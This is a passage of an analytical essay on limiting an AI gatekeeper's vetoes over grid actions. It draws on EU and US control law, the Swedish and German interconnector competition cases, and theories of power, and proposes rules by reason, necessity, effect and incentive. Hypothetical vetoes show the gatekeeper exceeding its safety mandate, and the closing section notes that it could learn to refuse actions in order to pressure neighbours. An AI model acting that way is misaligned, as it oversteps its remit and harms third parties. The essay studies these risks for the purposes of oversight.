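| Major investments | Usually control, but less so if only extremely large investments need approval or investment matters little in that market |
| Technology or new product lines | Possible evidence of control if these are central to the market |
| Changes to the company's statutes or capital, its sale or its winding up | Protection of a minority investor, so not control |

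A budget limits what a company can do, so a veto over the budget influences most of what the company does. A veto over winding the company up protects an investor's money but leaves the managers free to run the business. The Commission looks at all of a shareholder's vetoes together, though one may be enough to give the shareholder control. The shareholder doesn't need any influence over daily operations to have control.

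A gatekeeper would rarely meet this definition. It has no shares in the telecom company, no seat on its board and no contract to manage it. A contract can confer control without ownership, but only if it gives power over management and resources similar to an owner's and lasts a very long time. In one hotel case, the Commission accepted contracts of 10 to 15 years as long enough, but not a three-year contract. Economic dependence can confer control only in exceptional circumstances, for instance when a vital long-term supply agreement comes with structural links between the companies. A telecom company's dependence on the grid for power is not exceptional, because almost everyone depends on it. The Commission also warns that "control" may mean something different in other areas of law.

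The Commission's way of sorting vetoes is more useful here than its legal conclusion. An auditor can ask which of the neighbour's decisions the gatekeeper's approvals effectively determine, and whether those decisions are more like setting a budget or winding up a company. Refusing 900 MW while the backup link is down looks like an investor's protective veto, since the grid operator is protecting its own line. Approving 900 MW only if the link uses optical fibre would influence the neighbouring company's choice of technology. That could be a minor request for a national company with thousands of links, but it could dictate the investment plan of a small firm that only carries protection signals.

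The notice also covers states that act as public authorities, which resemble a gatekeeper more than shareholders do. A state's powers to protect the public interest are not control as long as they have neither the aim nor the effect of giving it decisive influence over the business. The distinction between aim and effect helps even if a private company runs the gatekeeper. V1 has a proper aim, but if the gatekeeper repeated it every windy evening, the effect could eventually be to decide how the telecom company spends its maintenance budget.

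A grid operator that falls outside merger law could still break competition law. Article 102 of the EU treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *EU Competition Law* (2014), bans the abuse of a dominant position, and the Commission has invoked it against Sweden's grid operator. The article's examples of abuse include making a contract conditional on obligations that have no connection with its subject. A working protection link is clearly connected with the safe flow on a line, unlike cheaper phone calls for the grid operator's staff.

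### De facto control in American telecom law

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum in the United States, has to approve transfers of control over a licence. It therefore needs a way to spot control that doesn't appear in the ownership documents. Its 1963 decision in *Intermountain Microwave* set out six factors, which amount to these questions:

- Does the licensee have unrestricted use of its facilities and equipment?
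- Who controls daily operations?
- Who makes and carries out policy decisions, including applications to the FCC?
- Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff?
- Who pays the bills, including operating expenses?
- Who receives the income and profits?

If the answers point to somebody other than the licensee, that person or company may have de facto control. Such control matters for auction discounts as well as for approvals. According to the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, the FCC gives small businesses discounts at spectrum auctions. To keep out sham companies, the FCC counts the revenues of anyone who controls the bidder in law or in fact.

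The FCC's *In re Applications of La Star Cellular Telephone Company* (1992) shows what evidence of hidden control can look like. La Star had applied to run a mobile network near New Orleans on frequencies reserved for applicants controlled by a local telephone company. An eligible company, SJI, owned 51% of La Star and had three of the five seats on its management committee. The minority partner, which was not eligible, could veto 13 kinds of action, including the appointment of the general manager, because these needed an 80% vote.

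United States Cellular (USCC) bought the minority stake in 1987. It then paid La Star's expenses, kept its accounts, prepared its budget and coordinated its engineering work. The management committee met only once during USCC's ownership. When the tax authorities asked SJI about a missing return, SJI passed the question to USCC.

La Star and USCC argued that USCC had never used its veto to coerce SJI. The FCC still rejected the application. It called the issue of control "essentially factual" and relied on the record of who had handled La Star's affairs. SJI could have delegated daily operations if it had shown that it was setting the policies. An appeals court vacated the decision in 1994, so the case is more useful as an example of relevant evidence than as settled law.

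Because the FCC looks at conduct, its questions can apply to a gatekeeper that owns nothing. However, they concern how a company is run internally, and a grid veto comes from outside. Suppose the gatekeeper approves 900 MW only if the telecom company repairs faults within two hours and keeps a crew on duty on windy evenings. These conditions affect the company's daily operations and staffing. The company still sets its other policies, pays its own bills and keeps its profits, so it would still be in control by most of the six questions. Dozens of such conditions, covering most of its sites, might change that.

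The FCC has since relaxed its approach for companies that lease spectrum to others. For leasing, *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers to the Development* (2003) replaced the *Intermountain Microwave* standard, which required licensees to have close working control of the facilities. Under the *De facto control standard for spectrum leasing arrangements* (2020), a licensee can keep control of leased spectrum by acting as its manager. An auditor should likewise give more weight to who sets a telecom company's policies than to who operates its equipment.

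The European approach is easier to use before a gatekeeper starts operating, because an auditor can read the design documents and list what the gatekeeper could block. Answering the American questions requires a record of what people have done. Once a gatekeeper has been running for a year, that record may reveal pressure that nobody designed into it.

### Whether unused power counts

European merger law counts a veto that nobody has used, and political theorists disagree about whether unused power should count. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), described A as having power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He proposed measuring it as a difference between two probabilities:

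Power = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Suppose the telecom company repairs 70% of faults within a day when the gatekeeper has refused a transfer, and 30% when it hasn't. If the faults are otherwise alike, the gatekeeper's power over prompt repair is 0.4. An auditor can estimate this figure from repair logs without judging anyone's motives.

One objection is that the most effective power may leave no trace in the logs. If the company installs a second backup link because it expects refusals, the gatekeeper may never have to refuse, and an auditor will have nothing to compare. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued similarly in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power by keeping issues from reaching a decision. An auditor can partly deal with this by comparing the company's conduct with and without a gatekeeper, instead of with and without a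 refusal.

Dahl's measure can also be too high. The company may repair the link sooner because the refusal told it about a fault it had missed. It would then be responding to information, as it would to a call from a customer. To separate the effect of the information from the effect of the refusal, the operator could report some faults without refusing anything, on evenings when the flow is below 600 MW anyway, and see how quickly the company repairs them.

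Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if that capacity is never used. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and nobody could stop him. On this account, a grid operator could dominate a telecom company even if the gatekeeper had never refused anything because of the company's conduct. It would be enough that the operator could start making such refusals without having to answer to anyone.

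The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have replied that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away little freedom. Pettit's account may also imply that domination is everywhere, since anyone with bolt cutters could interfere with the telecom company's cables. Pettit's defenders can answer that criminal law restrains that person, whereas a grid operator may face no such check. I find that answer convincing for a gatekeeper, because a software update can change how likely it is to refuse overnight.

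Pettit's account also applies to the people behind the software. A gatekeeper with a fixed rule can't act on a whim, but whoever sets its thresholds might. If the operator can change how soon the gatekeeper treats a silent link as down without giving reasons, the telecom company is at the operator's mercy on that point. An auditor who has listed the gatekeeper's effect scope already knows which outcomes depend on such choices.

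### Questions that decide a case

The legal tests and the theories suggest five questions to ask about a veto or a pattern of vetoes:

| Question | Evidence an auditor could collect | Answer that suggests control |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the neighbour's decisions does it affect? | Budgets, investment plans, maintenance policies | Decisions that direct the whole business |
| How often? | Refusals per year, and the share of sites or sales involved | Often enough that the neighbour plans around them |
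| Does the neighbour have an alternative? | Cost and delay of doing without the approval | None that it can afford |
| Is its conduct a condition of approval? | Verdicts before and after it changes its conduct | Refusals stop when it complies |
| Can it contest a refusal? | Time needed for a review, and the reviewer's powers | No review, or one that comes too late |

Whether a veto comes with a condition, and whether the neighbour has an alternative, should count for more than how often the veto is used. A condition imposed on a neighbour with no alternative can amount to control after a single refusal, as when the exchange's batteries are nearly flat. Frequent refusals that the neighbour can't avoid by changing its behaviour are a burden, but they don't give the gatekeeper control over how it runs its business. Frequency matters more when there is a condition, because a company can ignore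 a demand if that means being refused on two evenings a year, but may have to reorganise to meet it if that means a hundred.

If the gatekeeper approves 900 MW on few evenings before the company hires a particular contractor and on most evenings afterward, hiring that contractor may be an unwritten condition of approval. The change may also have an innocent explanation, such as the contractor doing better work. The auditor can check by replaying the same evenings with only the contractor's name changed.

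Whether a company can usefully contest a veto depends on how soon it gets a hearing. A hearing next month doesn't help a telephone exchange with four hours of battery power, but it could be soon enough for a telecom company that might have to replace hundreds of links, since the company wouldn't have spent much by then.

### Where the tests disagree about V1 to V4

V1 affects the company's decision about repairing one link. The company loses little by leaving the link broken, unless it has a contract that pays only while the link works. Approval depends on the state of the link, which is a kind of condition, but the company can choose how to repair the link and can contest a mistaken refusal by showing that the link works. A single V1 is therefore far from control.

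V2 affects a more important decision, because choosing when to sell is central to the £60 plants' business. The gatekeeper would approve the schedule if the plants promised to produce 100 MW, so its approval depends on their conduct. But the owners can decline, and they may earn more if they do. The gatekeeper therefore has almost no leverage over them under the formula c < pD, because D is zero or negative. It would have more if the owners could sell nothing without its approval and every approval required a promise.

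V3 keeps a trading firm solvent at the expense of South's buyers, who have no quick alternative to paying the higher price. Nothing they do will change the verdict, and they can't contest it if the log shows only a refused flow. The gatekeeper has decided who in the market loses money, but both legal tests would find no control, because they identify who runs a business and the gatekeeper isn't directing any company's budget, staff or investments.

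V4 keeps the mobile exchange running and requires nothing of the telecom company. The grid operator has to postpone its repairs or find another way to do them, such as providing a generator for the last two hours. The veto also gives the company less reason to buy bigger batteries. If the gatekeeper instead blocked every reconnection until the company had installed six-hour batteries at all its exchanges, it would be dictating a major investment.

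| Veto | European-style test | FCC-style test | Dahl's measure | Pettit's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | No control, unless approvals decide which links the company builds | No control | Some power, if repairs come sooner | Domination if the operator can change the fault rule unchecked |
| V2 | No control, unless every sale needs a promise | No control | Some power, if owners change when they run | Domination if the operator can change the forecast settings unchecked |
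| V3 | No control | No control | Some power, because the £120 plants run | Domination of South's buyers |
| V4 | No control, unless batteries become a condition | No control | None over the company, which carries on as before | Domination if the operator can end the protection at will |

Coleman's measure gives the same result for all four vetoes, because the gatekeeper scores 1 on prevention each time. Dahl's gives the same result for V1 and V3 in the electricity market, because the same plants run after either refusal. V3 as it stands is objectionable only under Pettit's account, because the gatekeeper has imposed a cost on buyers who have no say and no appeal.

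An auditor should therefore check separately whether a veto serves the mandate and whether it amounts to control. V3 and V4 fall outside a mandate to prevent overloads and shortages, even if each happens only once and controls nobody. V1 and V2 fall within it, but repetition and added conditions could turn them into control. For example, the gatekeeper could repeat V1 on a hundred evenings a year, accept only one design of link, and leave a company that depended on grid contracts with no timely appeal. It would then be making that company's investment decisions, even if safety justified every refusal.

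## How European law limited a grid operator's restrictions on trade

The closest precedent for a gatekeeper's refusals comes from Sweden. From at least 2002, the country's grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, cut the capacity it offered for electricity exports when it expected congestion inside Sweden. These cuts helped keep Danish prices high, even though Svenska kraftnät gave no orders to Danish power plants or buyers. The dispute ended with Svenska kraftnät making binding promises, and the EU later adopted a numerical limit for all its grid operators.

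### Why Sweden cut exports first

Sweden has a surplus of cheap power in the north but uses most of its electricity further south. The European Commission's *Swedish Interconnectors* (2010), the decision that closed the case, divides the country into four areas. In 2007 the two northernmost areas had 43% of production and 21% of demand, while the southernmost had 6% of production and 18% of demand. Exports to Denmark, Germany and Poland left from the south, so they used the same crowded north-south lines as power for Swedish cities.

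Svenska kraftnät had three quick ways to relieve those lines. It could divide Sweden into price zones, so that a higher price in the south would reduce demand and increase production there. It could counter-trade, paying plants south of a bottleneck to produce more and plants north of it to produce less. Or it could offer less capacity for exports, which would reduce the flow through Sweden before trading began.

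Swedish grid users paid for counter-trading through their tariffs, and price zones would have raised prices in southern Sweden. Cutting exports avoided both, and it left more cheap northern power for Swedish buyers and less for buyers abroad.

Between 2005 and 2008, Svenska kraftnät limited exports on its links to eastern Denmark, Germany, Poland and southern Norway in 26% to 34% of all hours. In most years the average cut was more than half of a link's capacity. When the cuts caused congestion at the border, power in eastern Denmark cost an average of about €36 per MWh more than in Sweden in 2006 and about €21 more in 2007.

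Those price gaps overstate the effect of the cuts, because Denmark relied on more expensive plants and would often have paid more anyway. Sadowska and Willems, in *Market Integration and Economic Efficiency at Conflict*, cite an estimate by Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy hired by the Danish grid operator. By that estimate, consumers in eastern Denmark lost about €100 million from the cuts between October 2000 and June 2006, and Swedish consumers gained €29 million to €36 million.

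### The case against the operator and its defence

Dansk Energi, an association of Danish energy companies, complained to the Commission in July 2006. It alleged that Svenska kraftnät was cutting exports to save on counter-trading and hold down Swedish prices, not to protect security of supply. The Commission extended the inquiry to all of Sweden's borders. In June 2009 it set out its concerns under Article 102, the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position.

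Svenska kraftnät was dominant because it had the exclusive right to run Sweden's transmission grid. It was part of the Swedish state, but it sold transmission services, so competition law treated it as a business. It could also restrict trade over a cable to Germany that belonged to two power companies, because power had to cross its grid to reach the cable.

The European Commission regarded carrying power to a Swedish town and carrying it to the border as equivalent services. Svenska kraftnät provided the first but often refused the second, which in effect discriminated against customers abroad. The Commission also relied on an earlier court ruling that a company can commit an abuse by acting in one market and causing harm in another. In this case, the operator's limits on transmission caused harm in foreign electricity markets. A company that runs a gatekeeper could therefore face a competition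 case over a market where it issues no instructions.

Svenska kraftnät replied that counter-trading was sometimes impossible, because it needed suitable plants in the right place at short notice. It also argued that counter-trading kept investors from seeing where new plants were needed, and that Swedish customers paid for it while Danish customers shared the benefit. Sadowska and Willems also mention a possible safety argument for cutting exports, which reduces flows a day ahead. Counter-trading happens close to real time and increases the risk of a blackout if too few plants can respond.

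The Commission's preliminary view was that Svenska kraftnät had not produced the evidence to justify its conduct. But the case covered only cuts made because of congestion inside Sweden, not cuts made for other reasons, such as unavailable equipment. V1 is closer to the excluded cuts because it responds to a failed telecom link.

### Binding promises without a finding of guilt

On 14 April 2010 the Commission accepted commitments from Svenska kraftnät and made them binding for ten years. A commitments decision closes a case without establishing whether the company broke the law, so the Commission did not rule on whether the export cuts were an abuse.

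The first commitment covered the 18 months that the operator needed to prepare price zones. Each day the operator had to estimate how far it would otherwise cut exports, then look for plants in Sweden and neighbouring countries that could relieve the congestion instead. It could leave out any plant that would cost more to use than power in the importing country. It then had to reduce the planned cut by as much as the remaining plants could cover.

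The second commitment was to divide Sweden into price zones by 1 November 2011 and stop cutting cross-border transmission capacity to manage congestion inside the country. Buyers in southern Sweden objected that their prices would rise. The European Commission agreed that this was likely but considered it an unavoidable result of ending the alleged discrimination.

The one exception was the West Coast Corridor, a pair of lines in western Sweden that had too few flexible plants nearby for either price zones or counter-trading to work. Svenska kraftnät could keep cutting cross-border capacity because of congestion there, but it had to build a new line by 30 November 2011. The Commission expected the line to solve the problem.

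Svenska kraftnät's *Swedish Interconnectors COMP Case No 39351 Monitoring Report No 17* (2020) describes cuts from 1 January to 19 April 2020, near the end of the ten years. The operator made no cuts to exports to Poland and cut exports to Germany in about 1% of hours, but it cut exports to eastern Denmark in 29% of hours, partly because of planned work on the link. It also listed congestion in the West Coast Corridor as a reason for cuts on six borders, more than eight years after the deadline for the new line. It attributed some cuts on the border with southern Norway to "unavailable system protection", which resembles the fault behind V1.

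These figures come from the operator and include cuts for every reason, so they can't be compared directly with those for 2005 to 2008. But they suggest that an exception tied to a construction project can outlast the project's deadline by many years.

### Whether the remedy was efficient

Sadowska and Willems argue that the Commission was wrong to treat every export cut as suspect, because some cuts make the best use of a crowded grid. In their model, a line from northern Sweden can carry 28 units of power to two groups of buyers, one in southern Sweden and one in Denmark. Both groups value power equally, so the best result is 14 units each. In the table, total benefit is the value of the power to its buyers minus the cost of producing it.

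| Method | Southern Sweden receives | Denmark receives | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut exports until no congestion remains in Sweden | 26 | 2 | 584 |
| Counter-trade without cutting exports | 8 | 20 | 692 |
| Counter-trade and cut exports partly | 14 | 14 | 728 |
| Price zones | 14 | 14 | 728 |

If the operator counter-trades without cutting exports, everyone can buy at a price of 20, and buyers order 40 units. The line can carry only 28, so the operator buys back 12 units in southern Sweden at 32 and resells them in the north at 14. It loses 216, which Swedish grid users eventually repay. Danish buyers keep some power worth little more than 20 to them, while Swedish buyers give up power worth up to 32. The Danes use too much because their price doesn't include the cost of the congestion they cause.

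The model supports the claim that a complete ban on export cuts can be wasteful, but the ban still recovers three-quarters of the benefit lost when the operator relies on export cuts alone. Sadowska and Willems chose the numbers for illustration and note that the ban could make things worse overall with different patterns of demand.

The ban in their model is also stricter than the interim commitment. The final text let the operator leave out plants that cost more than power in the importing country. In the model, this would stop the counter-trading once the two prices met at 14 units each. In practice, the operator often found no plants that could start quickly enough, and it raised export capacity slightly or not at all. The remedy therefore did little for Danish buyers before the price zones began, though it probably didn't cause much waste either.

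The objection is more persuasive against the Commission's evidence of discrimination, which included the gap between Swedish and Danish market prices. When the operator in the model counter-trades and partly cuts exports, Swedish buyers pay 18 and Danish buyers pay 26, though each group receives 14 units. Swedish grid users pay for the counter-trading through their tariffs. Sadowska and Willems propose comparing the Danish price with the price the operator pays for counter-traded power in southern Sweden, which is also 26. To an auditor who looked only at market prices, the operator would seem to favour Swedish buyers even though it had given both groups equal access to the line.

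Price zones don't prevent abuse by themselves. If the operator in the model declares that only 1.99 units can cross the border, the price falls to 14 throughout Sweden and rises to about 38 in Denmark, the same as when the operator relied on export cuts. Zones make this abuse easier to notice, but somebody still has to check whether the declared capacity is correct.

### Germany's limits on Danish power

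The Commission's next case of this kind, against the German grid operator TenneT, led to a guaranteed minimum capacity. TenneT restricted imports from western Denmark on windy days, when wind farms in northern Germany were already congesting its lines. According to the European Commission's *DE/DK Interconnector* (2018), TenneT normally offered no import capacity once German wind production exceeded 3,000 MW. In the first half of 2016, it offered an average of 13% of the 1,582 MW that the EU's energy regulators had calculated to be safe.

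TenneT argued that more imports on windy days could endanger its network. The Commission answered that TenneT could relieve the congestion by counter-trading or changing which plants ran, and that the cost of doing so did not justify the restriction.

The German and Danish authorities had already signed a declaration in 2017 to raise the minimum capacity in steps from 400 MW to 1,100 MW by 2020. The European Commission considered this inadequate because the minimum was too low, the increase was too slow, and the declaration was not binding. The declaration also let capacity fall below the minimum once Germany's costs reached €40 million a year, so the minimum might not have applied when it was most expensive to provide.

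TenneT disputed the Commission's assessment but offered commitments, which became binding in December 2018. After a six-month introductory phase, it guaranteed at least 1,300 MW of trading capacity in every hour. Enerdata's *EU requires TenneT boost power trading capacity between Denmark and Germany* puts this at about 75% of the link's technical capacity. The guarantee was to rise to 2,625 MW by January 2026 as new lines opened, though TenneT could offer less in some circumstances. The commitments last nine years, and a trustee monitors TenneT's compliance, according to Power Technology.

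If a company breaks such a commitment, Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU competition procedure, lets the Commission fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without proving that the original conduct was an abuse. The Commission would need to show only that TenneT had broken its commitment, which is far easier when the commitment specifies a number of megawatts.

### How the limit became a general rule

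EU law already restricted grid operators from cutting cross-border trade to solve domestic congestion, but it allowed exceptions for operational security, cost-effectiveness and limiting harm to the electricity market. Operators and regulators could argue over those exceptions for years. TenneT (2018) called its own commitments a sound interim solution until new trading rules took effect. Regulation 2019/943 introduced those rules and added a numerical requirement.

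*Decision No 17/2022* (2022), a ruling by the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER), explains that under the regulation a grid operator must not limit trade between price zones to solve congestion inside one of them. The operator complies if at least 70% of the capacity that is safe to use remains available for trade between zones. The other 30% can cover safety margins, power flowing within a zone, and power that leaves a zone and returns through a neighbour's lines.

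The percentage applies to what the grid can safely carry after allowing for equipment failures. If the line on the small grid joined two price zones, its minimum would be 630 MW while the backup telecom link worked and, provided that regulators accepted the lower safety limit, 420 MW while the link was down. The 600 MW left after V1 would therefore comply, but the 600 MW left after V3 would not, because the line could then safely carry 900 MW.

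An operator can apply for a temporary exception, called a derogation, if it expects to need one for operational security. The exception can last one year, or up to two if it becomes significantly smaller after the first. It must go no further than security requires, and it must not discriminate between trade within a zone and trade across its borders. Regulators in the affected countries have to be consulted, and ACER decides if they disagree. An operator that gets an exception must publish a plan for solving the underlying problem.

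### A Swedish exception refused

Svenska kraftnät applied for an exception on nine borders for 2022. It blamed a new east-to-west flow through Sweden, caused mainly by the closure of two nuclear reactors and the opening of a cable between Norway and Germany. It said it might not find enough plants in the right places to manage this flow while keeping the grid secure. Sweden's regulator was willing to grant the exception on the borders with Finland and western Denmark, but the Finnish and Danish regulators objected, so the decision passed to ACER.

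ACER tried to work out how much capacity Svenska kraftnät had been offering. The operator withheld the names of the lines that limited trade, so ACER could not check their stated capacities. For each hour it supplied a few lines that might have been the limiting one, because identifying the right one would have taken too much manual work. Some data were also missing or incomplete. ACER therefore calculated a high and a low estimate and used the average, which it described as only indicative:

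| Period | Average share available for trade | Hours below 70% | Average share in those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2021 | 84% | 20% | 57% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 75% | 29% | 58% |

A later passage of the decision swaps the two years' shares of hours below 70%, but the averages fit the version in the table. The figures end in June 2022, so they don't cover Sweden's current compliance.

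ACER refused the exception in October 2022 for three reasons. Svenska kraftnät had not shown that the exception was necessary for security, because counter-trading and changes to plants' schedules could probably have supplied the missing capacity. It had not proposed a minimum capacity during the exception. It had also not explained how it would avoid discriminating against cross-border trade, beyond promising to meet the 70% requirement as often as possible.

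Svenska kraftnät argued that it needed an exception even if suitable plants were unavailable for only a few periods a year. ACER disagreed that such rare emergencies justified a standing permission, because the regulation already allows coordinated cuts as a last resort when nothing else keeps the grid secure. The regional centres that coordinate those cuts must report them and, where necessary, recommend how to avoid them.

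Svenska kraftnät applied in October 2021, but its national regulator did not refer the dispute to ACER until April 2022. The refusal came less than ten weeks before the end of the year it covered, too late to help anyone plan most of that year's trade, though it could guide later applications.

### What carries over to a gatekeeper

In both competition cases, the Commission looked beyond the operator's safety argument and asked whether the operator could have protected the grid in a less restrictive way. An auditor can ask the same about V1. The operator might be able to allow 900 MW if it kept enough of South's £120 plants running to replace the extra flow quickly, but only if it could lower that flow before the line became unsafe. If it couldn't lower the flow in time, V1 would still be justified.

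A gatekeeper that can only refuse actions can't pay a plant to produce more, so the duty to look for alternatives has to fall on the grid operator or the AI controller that proposes actions. Otherwise the gatekeeper could restrict trade every time without anyone looking for a better solution.

The European approach also separates the normal limit from exceptional cases. The operator must meet a numerical requirement, apply in advance for permission to miss it, and give outsiders enough evidence to check the request. ACER's difficulties with Sweden's data show why that evidence is important. An operator that can hide from its regulator which line limits trade could also hide the reason for a gatekeeper's veto.

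Competition law would not apply to every gatekeeper. Svenska kraftnät sold a service, had a monopoly, and could lower costs for Swedish customers by restricting foreign ones. It also received a share of the income from congestion at the border, although EU rules prevented it from paying that income out as profit. A public safety body that ran a gatekeeper and earned nothing from the line might not count as a business under Article 102, which might then offer no remedy if the body's vetoes harmed the market.

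If the grid operator ran the gatekeeper itself, the law could apply directly. TenneT used a model based on past data to forecast flows and calculate how much import capacity to offer. The European Commission still treated the resulting limits as TenneT's conduct, and would probably do the same if an AI gatekeeper replaced the model.

The cases are less useful for vetoes close to real time. Svenska kraftnät and TenneT restricted capacity before the market traded it, so buyers and sellers could plan around the limit. A gatekeeper might refuse a transfer minutes before it was due, after traders had sold the power. Regulation 2019/943 allows an operator to cancel capacity that has already been sold, but only in an emergency, when it has to act quickly and cannot solve the problem by counter-trading or changing power plants' schedules.

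The 70% requirement also measures only access to power lines, so it would not help an auditor judge V4, in which the gatekeeper blocks repairs to keep a mobile exchange running. That veto could put the telecom company's needs ahead of the grid operator's maintenance without reducing trade between price zones.

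## Writing the rule that limits the veto

A regulator could limit a gatekeeper's veto in five ways, which lead to different verdicts on the four test vetoes.

| Limit | The gatekeeper may refuse only if | V1: backup link down | V2: plants may hold back | V3: trader may go bankrupt | V4: exchange may lose power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | The action threatens the grid | Allowed | Allowed if power would run short | Not allowed | Not allowed |
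| Necessity | No safe option would restrict others less | Allowed if nobody can lower the flow quickly | Allowed if no plant will promise the missing power | Allowed, but with a smaller cut | Allowed if nobody can supply a generator |
| Effect | The effect on neighbours stays within a set amount | Same verdict as V3 under a cost cap | Depends on the amount | Same verdict as V1 under a cost cap | Depends on the amount |
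| Incentive | It gains nothing by influencing a neighbour | Allowed | Allowed if it works without a higher price | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Referral | The grid is at risk, or the neighbour's authority wants the refusal | Allowed | Allowed if power would run short | Not allowed unless the market regulator wants it | Allowed if the telecom authority wants it |

### Limit by reason

The gatekeeper may use market and telecom conditions to predict a harm, but the harm itself must happen on the grid. It may refuse action a only if

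P(H | a, x, z) > p, for some H in M

Here x is the state of the grid, z is the state of the neighbouring systems, M is the list of grid harms in the mandate, and p is the highest acceptable probability. A broken telecom link can appear in z, but a trader's bankruptcy cannot appear as H.

Engineers make a similar separation in assume-guarantee contracts, which let them design a large system in parts. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares these contracts to component datasheets. Under the definition in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), a component meets its contract if it keeps its guarantee whenever the assumptions hold.

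In *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System*, Wooding, Lavaei and Soudjani (2023) write some of Great Britain's grid rules in this form. The rules concern frequency, which falls when supply drops below demand. After a sudden loss of supply of up to 1,320 MW, the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. After a larger loss, it may fall to 49.2 hertz but must return to the normal range within 60 seconds.

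The rule for larger losses is important because a contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. The small grid needs a second guarantee for the same reason:

- If the backup link works, the line can safely carry 900 MW.
- Whether or not the backup link works, the line can safely carry 600 MW.

*Pacti* (2023) gives the standard way to combine such contracts, in which each guarantee holds whenever its own assumption does. When the link fails, the gatekeeper can then fall back to 600 MW instead of refusing every flow.

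V1 passes because the harm is an unsafe flow on the line and the state of the link is only evidence. V2 passes only if the gatekeeper can show a shortage in megawatts, meaning that the £60 plants will produce less than the 100 MW South needs from them. If they are forecast to hold back 500 of their 700 MW, South will still have enough, and the gatekeeper must approve the schedule however high the price goes. V3 fails because a bankruptcy isn't a grid harm.

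V4 also fails, which shows the harm this limit can allow. The repairs go ahead, the mobile exchange loses power after four hours, and for the next two hours people in the town may be unable to call an ambulance. It would make little difference if the exchange also carried the line's backup link, because the controller could lower the flow to 600 MW before the batteries ran out. That would protect the line but not the phone service.

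Contracts are also harder to write when each side depends on the other. The telecom company may promise a working link as long as its exchange has power, while the grid operator promises that power as long as the link works. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) notes that designing contracts is much harder than using existing ones, especially when the reasoning is circular. Batteries can remove this circularity. If the company promises four hours of service without grid power, the grid operator can rely on the link during that time.

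A cautious contract can also increase the modelling error that a controller must tolerate. Wooding and colleagues simulated a three-area grid and designed a controller for each area. When they allowed for the worst disturbances that neighbouring areas could cause, this error nearly doubled for one area's controller, from 0.1016 to 0.1896.

Xiao and colleagues apply contracts to AI agents that use software tools. Their checker reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee, which could help a grid operator tell a telecom company's broken promise from a gatekeeper's mistake. But it blocks the agent in both cases. A gatekeeper that copied this design might stop the controller from lowering the flow just because the backup link had failed. The limit by reason would forbid that refusal as long as South's own plants could make up the difference.

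### Limit by necessity

Under this limit, the gatekeeper may refuse an unsafe action only if nobody has a safe alternative that would restrict others less. Let r be what will happen after a refusal, and let C measure how much an action restricts other people. The gatekeeper may refuse a only if a is unsafe and there is no available action b such that

b is safe and C(b) < C(r)

Control engineers call this principle minimal interference. In supervisory control theory, the goal is the least restrictive supervisor that still meets the specification. Malik's shield replaces an unsafe action with the safe one that changes the fewest controls.

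Counting refusals is a poor way to check for minimal interference. When Malik compared two safety filters on the same two-level controller, the standard shield rarely intervened and the stricter filter never did, though Malik describes the stricter one as slightly more conservative. A gatekeeper may rarely refuse because the controller has already stopped proposing ambitious actions.

In V1, the operator might have an alternative to cutting the flow. Suppose it runs 200 MW of South's £120 plants and reduces the £60 plants to 400 MW, while the line still carries 900 MW. The £60 plants can then increase their output by 300 MW if the flow has to fall to 600 MW. Generation under this schedule costs £84,000 an hour, compared with £90,000 after a refusal. The gatekeeper should approve the schedule if the operator can lower the flow before the line becomes unsafe.

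In V2, a promise of 100 MW from the £60 plants or an agreement with factories to use 100 MW less that evening would be less restrictive than refusing the schedule. In V4, the grid operator could supply a generator for the last two hours or split the work into two three-hour jobs, with time to recharge the batteries in between.

V3 shows why this limit isn't enough on its own. If saving the trading firm counted as a valid purpose, the gatekeeper would only have to save it in the least restrictive way. South's price doubles once the flow drops below 800 MW, so a flow of 799 MW would save the firm. That is a much smaller cut than in V3, but South's buyers would still pay an extra £90,000 an hour.

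The regulator also has to choose C. If C is measured in megawatts, the least restrictive response to V1 is the smallest cut in the flow. If it is measured by South's bills, cutting the flow from 900 MW to 800 MW hardly matters, but cutting one more megawatt is very expensive. Telecom companies might prefer a measure that includes pressure to carry out repairs. Each measure favours somebody, so the gatekeeper's operator shouldn't choose C alone.

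### Limit by effect

A regulator could instead cap the cost that refusals impose on a neighbour. Suppose South's buyers may lose at most £1 million a year to refusals. Eleven hours of V1 would use £990,000 of that. In the twelfth hour, the gatekeeper would have to approve 900 MW on a line that could safely carry only 600 MW. V3 would use up the cap at the same rate, because it has the same effect on buyers.

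A guaranteed minimum works better if it is a share of what the grid can safely carry, as in the EU's 70% rule, because it then never requires an unsafe flow. A gatekeeper could still abuse this rule. On the small grid, the minimum is 630 MW while the backup link works, so a gatekeeper could allow 640 MW to rescue the trading firm and comply, even though South's price would still double.

A minimum can also require a refusal. If the telecom company had a guarantee that no exchange would lose grid power for more than four hours, the gatekeeper would have to block the six-hour repair in V4. Whether blocking it is good depends on who set the minimum and whether they considered how delaying the repair would affect the grid.

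Limits on effects are therefore most useful for detecting when the gatekeeper has begun to refuse routinely. For example, three hours of V1 at £18,000 an hour cost £54,000, which is more than a £50,000 repair to the link. At that point, the regulator could require the grid operator to offer to pay for the repair, while the gatekeeper continues to refuse unsafe flows.

### Limit by incentive

If refusals tend to speed up repairs, a gatekeeper trained to improve the grid's performance may learn to refuse in order to speed them up. The limit by incentive lets it use information about a neighbour but removes any benefit from influencing that neighbour.

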